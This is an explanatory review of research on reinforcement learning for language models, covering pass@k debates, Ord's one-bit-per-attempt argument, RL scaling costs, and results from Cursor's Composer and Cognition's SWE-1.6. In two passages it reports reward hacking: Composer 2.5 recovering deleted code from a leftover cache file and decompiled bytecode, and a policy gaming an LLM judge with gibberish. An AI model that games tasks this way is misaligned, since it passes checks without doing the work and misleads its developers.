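Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model could solve. A base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, since a mathematics problem counts as solved if the final answer is right. The researchers therefore removed the AIME problems that were easy to guess and checked the reasoning on the hardest of the rest. They found valid reasoning in the base model's answers to five of the six problems they could judge, and in the trained model's answers to four of six. The curves for programming had the same shape, and guessing is much less of a concern there because the answer has to pass every test.

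The limit applied to training on a model's own attempts. But a model trained to imitate the written reasoning of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k.

The paper's results are less uniform than its summary, which says that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones as the number of attempts grows. Given 256 attempts at each of the 500 problems in the MATH500 set, models trained with six different reinforcement learning algorithms each solved between one and six more problems than the base model. These margins are too small to prove that training added anything, but they suggest that moderate training leaves the range of problems a model can solve roughly unchanged, and that the clear losses come with longer training.

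### When a task has many steps

Suppose a task needs five steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It then completes the whole task once in 100,000 attempts on average, and its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is about 0.26%. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, a single attempt succeeds 59% of the time. The base model would need about 89,000 attempts to have the same chance of succeeding at least once.

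| Steps in the task | Base model, 256 attempts | Trained model, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 100% | 90% |
| 2 | 92% | 81% |
| 3 | 23% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.26% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.000003% | 35% |

Training has the same effect on every step in this table, yet a test with 256 attempts would classify the one-step task as already within the base model's ability and the ten-step task as new.

"Already within the base model" can mean that the base model gives the solution a probability above zero. Practically any text meets this condition, because a language model assigns some probability to every next token. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would contain a correct answer given astronomically many attempts. In this sense, the claim cannot be refuted and gives no information about what training can do.

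The phrase can also mean that a solution turns up within a stated number of attempts. This can be tested, but the result depends on the number chosen and the length of the task. 256 attempts are many for a page of mathematics but very few for hundreds of actions that depend on one another. A model that got each step right 99% of the time and never corrected itself would write a valid plan of 1,729 steps, the length of GPT-5's, about once in 35 million attempts.

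A harness can also change the answer. If a program checked each of the five steps and let the base model retry only the failed step, the model would finish after about 50 single-step tries on average, with no change in its skill at each step.

The example leaves out how training would get from 10% to 90%. If the model practised only the five-step task, in groups of eight attempts, about one group in 12,500 would contain a success to reinforce. If it practised the steps separately, 57% of the groups would contain both successes and failures. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model to complete a long task that it almost never completed before, but the model has to learn the skill from shorter or easier tasks that use the same steps.

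### Later tests on mathematics

Several later experiments with small models showed much the same pattern as Yue and colleagues had found. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the model solved all 29 without the reinforcement learning. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19. The trained model also failed all ten problems that the base model had failed, and the team cancelled a planned longer training run.

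A longer run might have ended differently. In May 2025, a month after Yue and colleagues' paper, Liu, Diao and co-authors claimed in *ProRL* that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. According to *What Broke & Why*, their recipe combines more training steps with varied tasks and periodic resets of the reference model, an earlier copy that training keeps the model close to. The team that cancelled its run acknowledges that it had not tested this recipe. The extra steps alone are unlikely to be the decisive part, because in Yue and colleagues' runs, more steps steadily lowered the score for 256 attempts.

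Researchers also disagree about what would count as expansion. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tested a one-billion-parameter model at 13 checkpoints during training. The share of problems it solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, which they took as proof that the model already had the knowledge before training. By the test that Yue and colleagues used, this rise is evidence of expansion, though the rise is small. Treating both a fall and a rise as evidence that training adds nothing would make that claim impossible to disprove.

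Bangera and Gupta also found that the model's internal signs of a reasoning mistake became no clearer during training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), by contrast, reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training and present at the end. Neither finding shows whether a trained model can solve problems that its base model cannot.

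The most useful reply explains why the score for many attempts falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, start from the fact that developers usually make only 8 or 16 attempts at each training problem. If one of eight succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the estimated pass@256 is

1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶

which differs from 1 by about one part in 10¹⁵. More practice on that problem can't raise its pass@256 any further. It can still concentrate the model on the few solutions it already favours, and other problems may suffer. Most updates in ordinary training go to problems of this kind. In one run by Chen and colleagues, going from the 5th to the 20th pass through the training problems raised the score for one attempt from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the score for 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

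*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives a related account, in which training helps on problems where the model's most common answer is right and hurts on problems where the model sometimes finds the right answer but gives a wrong one more often.

A model's overall score can fall even as it learns to solve new problems. Chen and colleagues tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable early in training, while a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. When they then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, the model's score over 256 attempts on difficult tests rose above the base model's.

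That result is surprising because the usual group method learns from differences in score between attempts, and eight equal failures have none. Chen and colleagues score a failure as −1 instead of 0, which presumably lets training push the model away from the wrong answers it tried, even when every attempt fails. By contrast, *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that models fail to learn some problems even when they occasionally earn a reward on them.

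### Gains from a curriculum with a teacher

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains. The researchers had a model attempt each training problem 256 times to find those it solved rarely or never. They then trained the model to imitate a teacher's worked solutions to a few of these, and followed this with ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated the cycle three times with each of five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

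The curriculum raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, averaged across three mathematics tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The curriculum also made 226 of the 538 cases in which a starting model had failed all 256 attempts solvable.

Some of those 226 problems may have been solved by luck. Cai and colleagues calculate that a model which fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 1.16% (with 95% confidence), so a second run might succeed without any training. Chance could also turn solved problems into unsolved ones, but only about 38 changed that way, and the total number of failures fell from 538 to 350.

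The measurements have other weaknesses. For one Qwen model, Cai and colleagues count 86 unsolved problems, but their percentages imply 53. A model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning got only 15% of MATH500 right on the first attempt, while an older and supposedly weaker one got 50%. Something in the test, perhaps a limit on answer length, seems to have lowered the stronger model's score, and part of its later gain could come from learning to work within that limit.

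Even if the gains are real, reinforcement learning did not produce them alone. Each model also imitated 60 to 103 teacher solutions over the three rounds. That is very few, but Yue and colleagues had already said that a teacher can add new reasoning. The experiment compares the full method with the starting model and with ordinary reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much the models would have gained from imitating the teacher without the reinforcement learning that followed.

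In the control group, ordinary reinforcement learning without a teacher raised one model's share of AIME 2025 problems solved in 256 attempts from 12.2% to 36.7%, but lowered another model's share of MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%. These uneven results don't seem to reflect a fixed limit, but they also give developers no assurance that training will increase the number of problems a model can solve.

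### Agents that search and use tools

Yue and colleagues tested models that answered in a single turn. They suggested that repeated interaction with an environment might get past the limit, because an agent sees new information that it did not generate.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* using PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may use up to T rounds of interaction. T matters because some tasks need a minimum number of rounds, however often the agent tries. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent must first look up the director and then search for that person. A thousand attempts with one search each will fail unless the model already knows part of the answer.

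The agent was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that could search ten paragraphs of text per question. One copy was trained on 200 questions by reinforcement learning, and another on demonstrations for the same questions (supervised fine-tuning). Each version then made 64 attempts at each of 100 new two-stage questions like the one about the director.

| Version of the agent | Solved in 64 attempts | Gained over the base model | Lost |
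|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77 | – | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 81 | 5 | 1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73 | 3 | 7 |

On a single attempt, the base model scored slightly higher than the version trained by reinforcement learning, 36.3% against 33.5%. The trained agent caught up at about four attempts, and its lead grew with more attempts. Yue and colleagues had seen the reverse in mathematics.

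A gain of five questions against a loss of one is weak evidence, because a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time if training had no effect. Mathematics problems in the same experiment give an idea of how much noise to expect. The agent had not practised them, yet three became solvable and three stopped being solvable. The evidence is stronger if the questions that need two independent searches are included. The total is then ten gained and two lost, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

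The evidence for a difference between the two training methods is stronger. Nine of the two-stage questions were solvable only after reinforcement learning, and one only after supervised fine-tuning. The demonstrations used for fine-tuning seem to have narrowed the agent's behaviour. Over 64 attempts at a question, the base model used an average of 40 different sequences of searches, compared with 46 for the agent trained by reinforcement learning and 15 for the fine-tuned agent. Zhai and colleagues built the demonstrations from the dataset's notes on which paragraphs held the answer, so the result is weak evidence about imitating a strong teacher.

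Zhai and colleagues explain the gain in a way that is close to Yue and colleagues' view. Both the base model and the trained agent stopped benefiting after two rounds of search, so training had made the agent better at turning what it found into a correct answer, not at searching deeper. Zhai and colleagues call this "reweighting": reinforcement learning shifts the agent towards strategies that the base model already used. They define expansion as solving a problem that the base model would never solve in unlimited attempts, which a test with 64 attempts cannot show. In the five-step example, training also only makes existing steps more likely, yet the agent goes from almost never completing the whole task to completing it more often than not.

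Giving a model a tool is not enough for reinforcement learning to much widen the range of problems it can solve. In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) gave a model a calculator for a game in which it must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. On 1,024 new problems, the best form of reinforcement learning raised the share solved in one attempt from 35.8% to 66.0%, but the share solved within 16 attempts only from 73.7% to 76.6%. The calculator raised the 16-attempt score more. With another algorithm and equal amounts of training, models without a calculator solved 66.6% of problems within 16 attempts, and models with one solved 74.0%. Most of the increase in range came from the harness and a little supervised training in how to use it.

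*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (November 2026) provides the broadest and most recent evidence on agents. It found that agents trained by reinforcement learning stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. The result held across three training algorithms, several models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and tasks including a grid game, multi-turn programming and command-line work. One of the algorithms was GRPO, which was used for most of the original results, so the kind of task seems to matter more than the algorithm.

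### One claim, two verdicts

For static reasoning, where a model reads a problem and writes one answer, the claim held in part. Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, and the base model often catches up given enough attempts. But the base model is not a strict upper bound, since some trained models solve more problems than it does in the same number of attempts. The evidence on both sides comes mainly from small models and does not show what happens in the largest training runs.

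Cui, Zhu and colleagues write in their 2026 survey, *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models*, that the base model's boundaries "remain largely unbreached". They attribute this to models learning only from their own attempts, the vast number of possible actions, and the rarity of rewards. These reasons are sound, but the survey offers no new measurements. The claim appears where the survey introduces a 2025 method that adds outside data to get past the limit.

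The claim that training cannot take a model beyond its base model's abilities failed as a general rule for agents. Yue and colleagues never made the claim that broadly, and they named repeated interaction as a likely way to exceed the limit. In the November study, trained agents kept their lead over base models as attempts increased, which anyone who extends the limit to agents has to explain. Repetition also doesn't help a base model catch up on tasks such as booking travel or sending email, where an agent cannot make 256 attempts and discard the failures.

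The question can't yet be tested on the strongest agents, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base models. A better test than any done so far would be to compare pass@k on tasks hundreds of steps long before and after a commercial training run, such as those behind Cursor's Composer models for programming.

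## Sparse reward and the cost of more reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent that writes 30,000 tokens to fix a bug gets a single pass-or-fail reward. During pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, it gets a correction on every token. This difference led to two predictions in 2025. Toby Ord expected reinforcement learning to make models very good at the tasks they were trained on, but to add less general ability than pre-training had. He and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, also expected further reinforcement learning to become so expensive that progress might slow.

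### One bit per attempt

Ord set out the information argument in September 2025, in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. It counts in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an agent passes a task with probability p, the result of one attempt carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, and no training method can learn more than that from the result. An expected result carries little information. When an agent passes 1% of the time, each failure carries only about 0.014 bits. A pass carries 6.6 bits but comes once in a hundred attempts, so the average is about 0.08.

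| Chance of passing | Bits per attempt | Attempts per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 25% or 75% | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 | 12 |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.011 | 88 |

The table is symmetrical, which makes high reliability hard to train. To get from 99% to 99.9%, an agent has to practise on tasks where almost every attempt succeeds and so teaches it almost nothing. Ord raised this problem in a footnote. At low pass rates, the usual group method does worse than the table suggests. If an agent passes 1% of the time and makes eight attempts per group, all eight fail in 92% of groups, and the agent learns nothing from those groups.

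Predicting text gives a model far more information. A model that chooses among 100,000 possible tokens can learn at most about 16 bits from seeing the right one. Most tokens are fairly predictable, so Ord put the figure at about three bits for most of training. As a check, he assumed GPT-4 had about 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ tokens of training text. Its weights could then store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, or three bits per token.

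A 2025 reasoning model might write 10,000 tokens before it gets its one bit of feedback, and agents write more. METR allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task, input and output combined, and Ord guessed that a million output tokens would be typical for tasks at the limit of o3's ability. One bit per million tokens is three million times less than the three bits per token from pretraining, and the gap grows as tasks get longer.

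Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, made a related complaint in October 2025. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he described training on outcome rewards as "sucking supervision through a straw". He objected to noise as well as scarcity, because training also reinforces the wrong turns in a successful attempt, whereas a person would review the work and decide which parts had gone well. Karpathy called reinforcement learning terrible but said that everything before it was much worse, because earlier models could only imitate people.

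### Why a few bits can be enough

Ord gave several reasons for caution about his comparison. Both figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less. Developers can also give partial credit. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though Ord doubted that a model could use more than a few of them. Some bits are also more useful than others. Information about whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while pre-training also teaches a model the exact wording of hasty comments on discussion boards.

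That last reason may explain most of the puzzle. Beren Millidge, who at first agreed with Ord, develops it in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). Reinforcement learning often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect results within a few hundred or a few thousand updates. Strong gains can appear after ten, whereas ten updates of pre-training achieve practically nothing. Millidge thinks this is because most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to any one task, while the pass-or-fail bit concerns exactly what the developer wants. A few such bits can sharpen a skill that the model nearly has, but they can't teach it a language from scratch, so reinforcement learning needs a strong base model.

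One of Millidge's supporting arguments doesn't count against Ord's arithmetic. He says that if information per token were what counted, a model should learn more by imitating its own successful attempts, since imitation gives a correction on every token. In practice this works less well than reinforcement learning. But the model wrote those tokens itself, so the only thing it learns from outside is which attempts passed, and reinforcement learning uses the same information. The speed of the gains is better evidence that the arithmetic is a poor guide to how much a model can improve at a task.

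Ord expected reinforcement learning to produce narrow gains because of its low information rate. Game-playing programs had shown this pattern years before, such as a DeepMind system that was superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses. He also expected fewer surprises like those of GPT-3 and GPT-4, whose users found abilities the developers hadn't known about. Ord gave a mechanism for this prediction but no quantity or date, so it can't be scored as stated.

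### What a tenfold increase costs

In May 2025, Epoch AI asked how long the rapid growth in reinforcement learning could last. OpenAI had used about ten times as much computation on it for o3 as for o1 four months earlier. Few developers published absolute figures, but Epoch estimated that DeepSeek-R1 had used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations for reinforcement learning. These cost about $1 million, a fifth of what DeepSeek had spent on pre-training the base model. The largest training runs of any kind used more than 10²⁶ operations, so reinforcement learning had room to grow.

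That room would run out quickly. If reinforcement learning compute starts at R1's level and grows tenfold every three to five months, while the largest training runs start at 10²⁶ operations and grow fourfold a year, it catches up in about 8 to 15 months. After that, it can grow only as fast as training as a whole, fourfold a year instead of roughly a thousandfold. Epoch expected this perhaps within a year and wrote that progress in reasoning models "may slow down after this point". It added that developers might run short of suitable problems, and that better data or algorithms might keep progress fast anyway.

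Five months later Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, estimated how much the extra computation buys. He started from two charts that OpenAI had published with o1, both showing scores on the AIME mathematics contest. In one, a hundred times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%. In the other, a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to about 66%. Both charts have a logarithmic horizontal axis, and the second line is about half as steep. The same gain therefore takes twice as many factors of ten, so it takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match 100 times more inference. In general,

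R times more reinforcement learning ≈ √R times more inference

and a tenfold increase in training is worth about a threefold increase in thinking time. Later models fitted the rule. Over a ten-thousandfold range of training, OpenAI's scores on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88%. And o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 for the same result.

The figure of 10,000 is rough. A rise from 33% to 66% is 16.5 points for each tenfold increase in computation, and at that rate a 60-point rise would take about 4,300 times more computation. Ord reached 10,000 by rounding the slope to exactly half.

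This poor exchange rate had hardly mattered while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the bill. Let pre-training cost 1 and reinforcement learning cost r. Ten times more reinforcement learning then multiplies the total by

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

At parity, r is 1. The total rises from 2 to 11, which is 5.5 times as much.

| Cost of reinforcement learning before | Total before | Total after | Total grows by a factor of |
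|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of pre-training | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| 10% of pre-training | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Equal to pre-training | 2 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 10 times pre-training | 11 | 101 | 9.2 |

Under Ord's rule, every row has the same benefit. xAI had shown a chart in July 2025 suggesting that its Grok 4 was already at parity. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to it, and that one more tenfold increase might bring another jump beyond GPT-5. After that, he expected "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". He estimated that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning.

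Expensive training can still be worth buying because a developer pays for it once but pays for inference every time someone uses the model. When reinforcement learning already costs as much as pretraining, scaling it up tenfold adds 4.5 times the existing training bill. The company could get the same gain by spending three times as much on every answer. The extra training is cheaper if running the model over its lifetime would otherwise cost more than 2.25 times the existing training bill. Ord noted that the leading developers already spent more on running their models than on training them. His numbers show that cheap scaling was ending, but not that companies would stop scaling.

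### Epoch's reply

In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* challenged both of Ord's main claims. It called the data on reinforcement learning thin, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts and the slopes rest on a handful of points. Better methods can also change the slope. In one study of how reinforcement learning scales, an improved algorithm gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as the standard one, although at far smaller scales than o1. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient in 2024, when it was a small fraction of the company's costs.

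The other claim was that reliance on inference would be a lasting burden. Epoch replied that the price of any given level of ability falls fast, very roughly five- to tenfold a year. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took o4-mini 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Epoch warned that such trends may overstate the abilities of small models, which often copy larger ones and do especially well on benchmarks.

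The reply is convincing for a fixed task, since work that costs $50,000 this year may cost $5,000 next year. It is less convincing for the newest and hardest tasks, where users pay the full price at launch, and Epoch accepted that those costs can be large. Epoch also agreed with Ord that reinforcement learning helps largely because it lets models make good use of longer outputs.

### Composer and SWE-1.6

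Two makers of coding tools soon published results that bear directly on Ord's claim. Each had trained a new model from the same base model as its predecessor, but with far more reinforcement learning. The results are the companies' own claims about products they sell.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company used 20 times as much reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 as for Composer 1, and that post-training took more computation than pre-training the base model. Cursor saw continued improvement, especially on hard tasks, and concluded that developers can keep scaling this kind of training "with predictable intelligence improvements". Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which also covers the next model, gives the scores on CursorBench, a private set of tasks from the company's own engineers.

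| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Kimi K2.5, the starting point for Composer 2 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

With 20 times the training computation, Composer 1.5 gained 6 to 9 points on the three benchmarks, or about 5 to 7 points for each tenfold increase. More training still helped, but the gain was modest for that much computation. The extra training may not be the only cause, because Cursor also taught the model to summarise its work whenever it ran out of context, so that it could continue on long tasks.

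In March 2026, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reported a similar experiment in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026). It trained a model on the same base as SWE-1.5, with an improved method and about a hundred times more computation available. An unfinished version scored 11% higher than SWE-1.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of long programming tasks. Cognition doesn't say whether this means 11 percentage points. Even if it does, the gain is only 5.5 points for each tenfold increase in available computation, much like Composer's.

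Both Cognition models ran in the same harness with the same settings, so the harness doesn't explain the difference. The newer model's greater use of inference might explain part of it. That model thought for longer and took more turns on hard problems, which is how Ord expected reinforcement learning to improve performance. It also reasoned in loops and checked its own work too often, which Baronio and colleagues counted among the undesirable effects of large-scale reinforcement learning.

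Composer 2, released in March 2026, improved much more than Composer 1.5 did, but it is a poorer test because Cursor also changed the base model. It switched to Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, and gave it more pre-training on code before reinforcement learning. In an experiment with a smaller model, Cursor gave three copies different amounts of this extra pre-training, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code earned higher rewards afterwards. If that holds for large models, pre-training and reinforcement learning strengthen each other, and it makes little sense to credit either one with the whole gain.

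Scores also depend on the harness. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 on SWE-bench Multilingual in Cursor's harness, but its developer reports 73.0 in another, only 0.7 points below Composer 2's 73.7. Composer 2's improvement on Terminal-Bench remains when the baseline is the developer's own figure for Kimi K2.5, 50.8.

Composer 2 also provides evidence on whether training can take an agent beyond what its base model could reach. *Composer 2 Technical Report* shows that during reinforcement learning, both the average score and the best-of-k score, which counts only the best of k attempts, rose on tasks kept out of training. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite for mathematics when k was large. The comparison depends on the size of k, because their trained models also did better than the base when they got only a few attempts. Still, Composer 2 is a large commercial model working on real programming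 tasks, whereas most of the earlier evidence came from small models and contest problems.

Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, started from the same Kimi checkpoint as Composer 2. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives no best-of-k result, so it is unclear whether both scores kept rising. It does describe a practical version of the information problem. As training went on, the model began to solve most of its practice tasks, and a model learns little from tasks it already solves. Cursor therefore chose and created harder ones throughout the run, using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one kind of synthetic task, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase, and the model has to rebuild it so that the original tests pass.

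The model found ways around some of these tasks. In one case it discovered a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor says its monitoring tools caught these cases. Such a success wastes an attempt and also does harm, because the one bit of feedback the model gets trains it to repeat the workaround.

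### More signal from each attempt

Developers can give a model more feedback by rewarding each step instead of only the final answer, but Karpathy explained in Patel's interview why this is hard. A program can check a final answer against the correct one, but nobody has a simple rule for how much credit a partial solution deserves. Developers therefore use another language model as a judge of the steps, and the model in training learns to get high scores for bad solutions. Karpathy recalled a run in which the rewards suddenly became perfect. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge rated as certainly correct. He thought such a judge might work for 10 or 20 training updates, but not for hundreds.

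Cursor trained Composer 2.5 with text feedback on individual mistakes, alongside the ordinary reward for the whole attempt. If an agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message, and then makes hundreds of good calls and passes, the mistake barely affects the outcome reward, which may even reinforce it. Cursor's method inserts a short hint at the faulty turn, such as a list of available tools. The hint makes the model less likely to make the wrong call and more likely to make a valid one. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with the hint, for that turn only.

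This method addresses Karpathy's complaint about noise because it applies the correction to the step that caused the error. The correction also carries more information than a pass or fail, since it adjusts the probability of every possible token at that point. But the method requires finding the bad turn and writing a correct hint, which is easy when the problem is a missing tool and much harder when it is a poor plan. Cursor applied the method to coding style and communication as well as tool errors, but reports no separate score for its contribution.

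Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026), in *Environments as Scaffold*, changed the environment instead. A standard environment responds to each action with a bare description, and an agent that never reaches the goal by chance gets no reward to learn from. Their environment added useful information in half the cases, chosen at random. During the first hundred updates, it suggested a next step early in an attempt, such as entering the laboratory to look for a metal spoon. During the second hundred, it gave fuller information about the state of the task later in the attempt.

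The researchers trained two Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using three algorithms, and tested them without the extra help. Across the six comparisons, the enriched environments improved the average score by 2.82 points. On SciWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, scores rose in every comparison, by between 1.6 and 7 points. The smaller model had solved 3.9% of those tasks before training. At that rate, the outcome of an attempt carries at most about a quarter of a bit of information, so hints that make success more common also make each attempt more informative.

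But the help lowered one model's score from 41% to 34% on requests that lacked essential information, where the agent should ask a question before acting. Yuan and colleagues suspect that agents used to reliable hints become too ready to go ahead without asking.

A third approach is to lengthen tasks gradually. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *KLong*, trained a model with 106 billion parameters to reproduce the results of published machine-learning papers, a job that can take an agent 12 hours. They first had it imitate thousands of attempts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in three stages, with limits of two, four and six hours per attempt. A judging model scored each attempt against a detailed list of criteria, so the agent could earn partial credit.

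| Stage of training | Score on PaperBench |
|---|---|
| Before imitating long attempts | 38.63 |
| After imitating them | 55.92 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2-hour limit | 57.29 |
| Reinforcement learning, 4-hour limit | 58.65 |
| Reinforcement learning, 6-hour limit | 62.59 |

Most of the 23.96-point improvement came from imitation, and reinforcement learning added 6.67 points. The gradual schedule's contribution is hard to isolate because the stages differ in total training as well as in the time limit. A run with a six-hour limit from the start would be the natural comparison.

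The reinforcement learning did little to improve the model at other kinds of work. After training, the model solved 314 of the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, up from 304. It solved 8 of 48 hard terminal tasks, up from 7, and 23 of 300 security tasks, up from 15. The gains are encouraging, but none is clearly more than chance. This result fits Ord's expectation that improvement would be deep but narrow, though one training run is weak evidence.

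In all three cases, the gains are modest or nobody has measured them separately. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data, and thinks developers have mainly broadened and improved the data. Cursor's 25-fold increase in synthetic tasks fits that view. If he is right, developers got around sparse reward largely by paying for more attempts at better-chosen tasks.

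### Whether progress slowed

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that the computation used for reinforcement learning would catch up with that of the largest training runs within about a year, and that progress might then slow. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale, can be used to check whether progress slowed. Epoch AI rates OpenAI's o1 at about 142 in December 2024, GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026.

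From o1 to GPT-5, the index rose 11 or 12 points a year. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, it rose at about 16 points a year. Two models are too few to establish a trend, so the higher rate isn't good evidence of acceleration. Epoch's fit to the leading scores, published in September 2026, shows a steady rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. On this measure, the predicted slowdown did not appear in the 16 months after the forecast. Artificial Analysis, which also ranks models, lists a newer model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra.

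The computation half can't be tested yet, because no one has published an estimate of training compute for any closed frontier model released in 2026, let alone one that separates reinforcement learning from pre-training. Without those figures, two explanations fit the index equally well. Reinforcement learning may have reached the limit while better data and algorithms kept progress going, as Epoch had said they might. Or it may not have reached the limit yet, and the slowdown could still come.

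The index also cannot show what produced the gains. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Benchmark scores also depend on how much inference compute a model uses, and Ord had expected gains from inference to continue. The steady rise is therefore strong evidence against a general stall, but weak evidence against his claim that reinforcement learning yields little improvement per dollar.

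That claim still stands for the few models with public figures. Composer 1.5 and perhaps SWE-1.6 gained 5 to 7 points for each tenfold increase in computation, when the extra computation was no longer a negligible expense for either company. Whether cheap scaling has ended for the largest developers can't be tested yet, because they keep their training costs private. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total computation. This may be because more reinforcement learning on the old base no longer looked like the best use of money, or only because Cursor had gained access to a very large data centre.

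## Software engineering and computer use

Cursor and Cognition train their agents on programming, where tests can check the result. In 2025 several commentators predicted that agents would stay weak at longer, messier digital work, such as collecting a year's receipts from a dozen websites. Since then, agents have finished software projects that would have taken a team months, but agents that operate a computer through its screen still fail to finish most long tasks, according to published scores that count only full completion.

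### The forecasts and their dates

On 1 January 2025, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, listed 25 predictions for the year in *Review of past predictions*. He was highly confident that companies would hype agents all year and that agents would remain "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases". In *AI agents hype versus reality redux*, he argued that nobody can build reliable agents without solving hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things as fact, and that nobody has a principled solution.

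That prediction has a date and a mechanism but no success rate. The optimists were just as vague. Marcus recalled in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* (2025) that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that the first agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce.

A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct and judged that agents had not become reliable. He was right about 2025 in any everyday sense of "reliable". The best agent on METR's chart that December had a 50% horizon of just under five hours, but METR put its 80% horizon at only about 27 minutes. It would therefore have failed about one in five software tasks that take a person that long.

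In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, published on 2 June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) explained why he would bet against reliable computer-use agents arriving by the end of 2026. These agents work much as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had told him that they expected reliable ones by then. In their example, a user says "Go do my taxes", and the agent searches through email and online orders, writes to people for missing invoices, asks the user about doubtful expenses and files the return.

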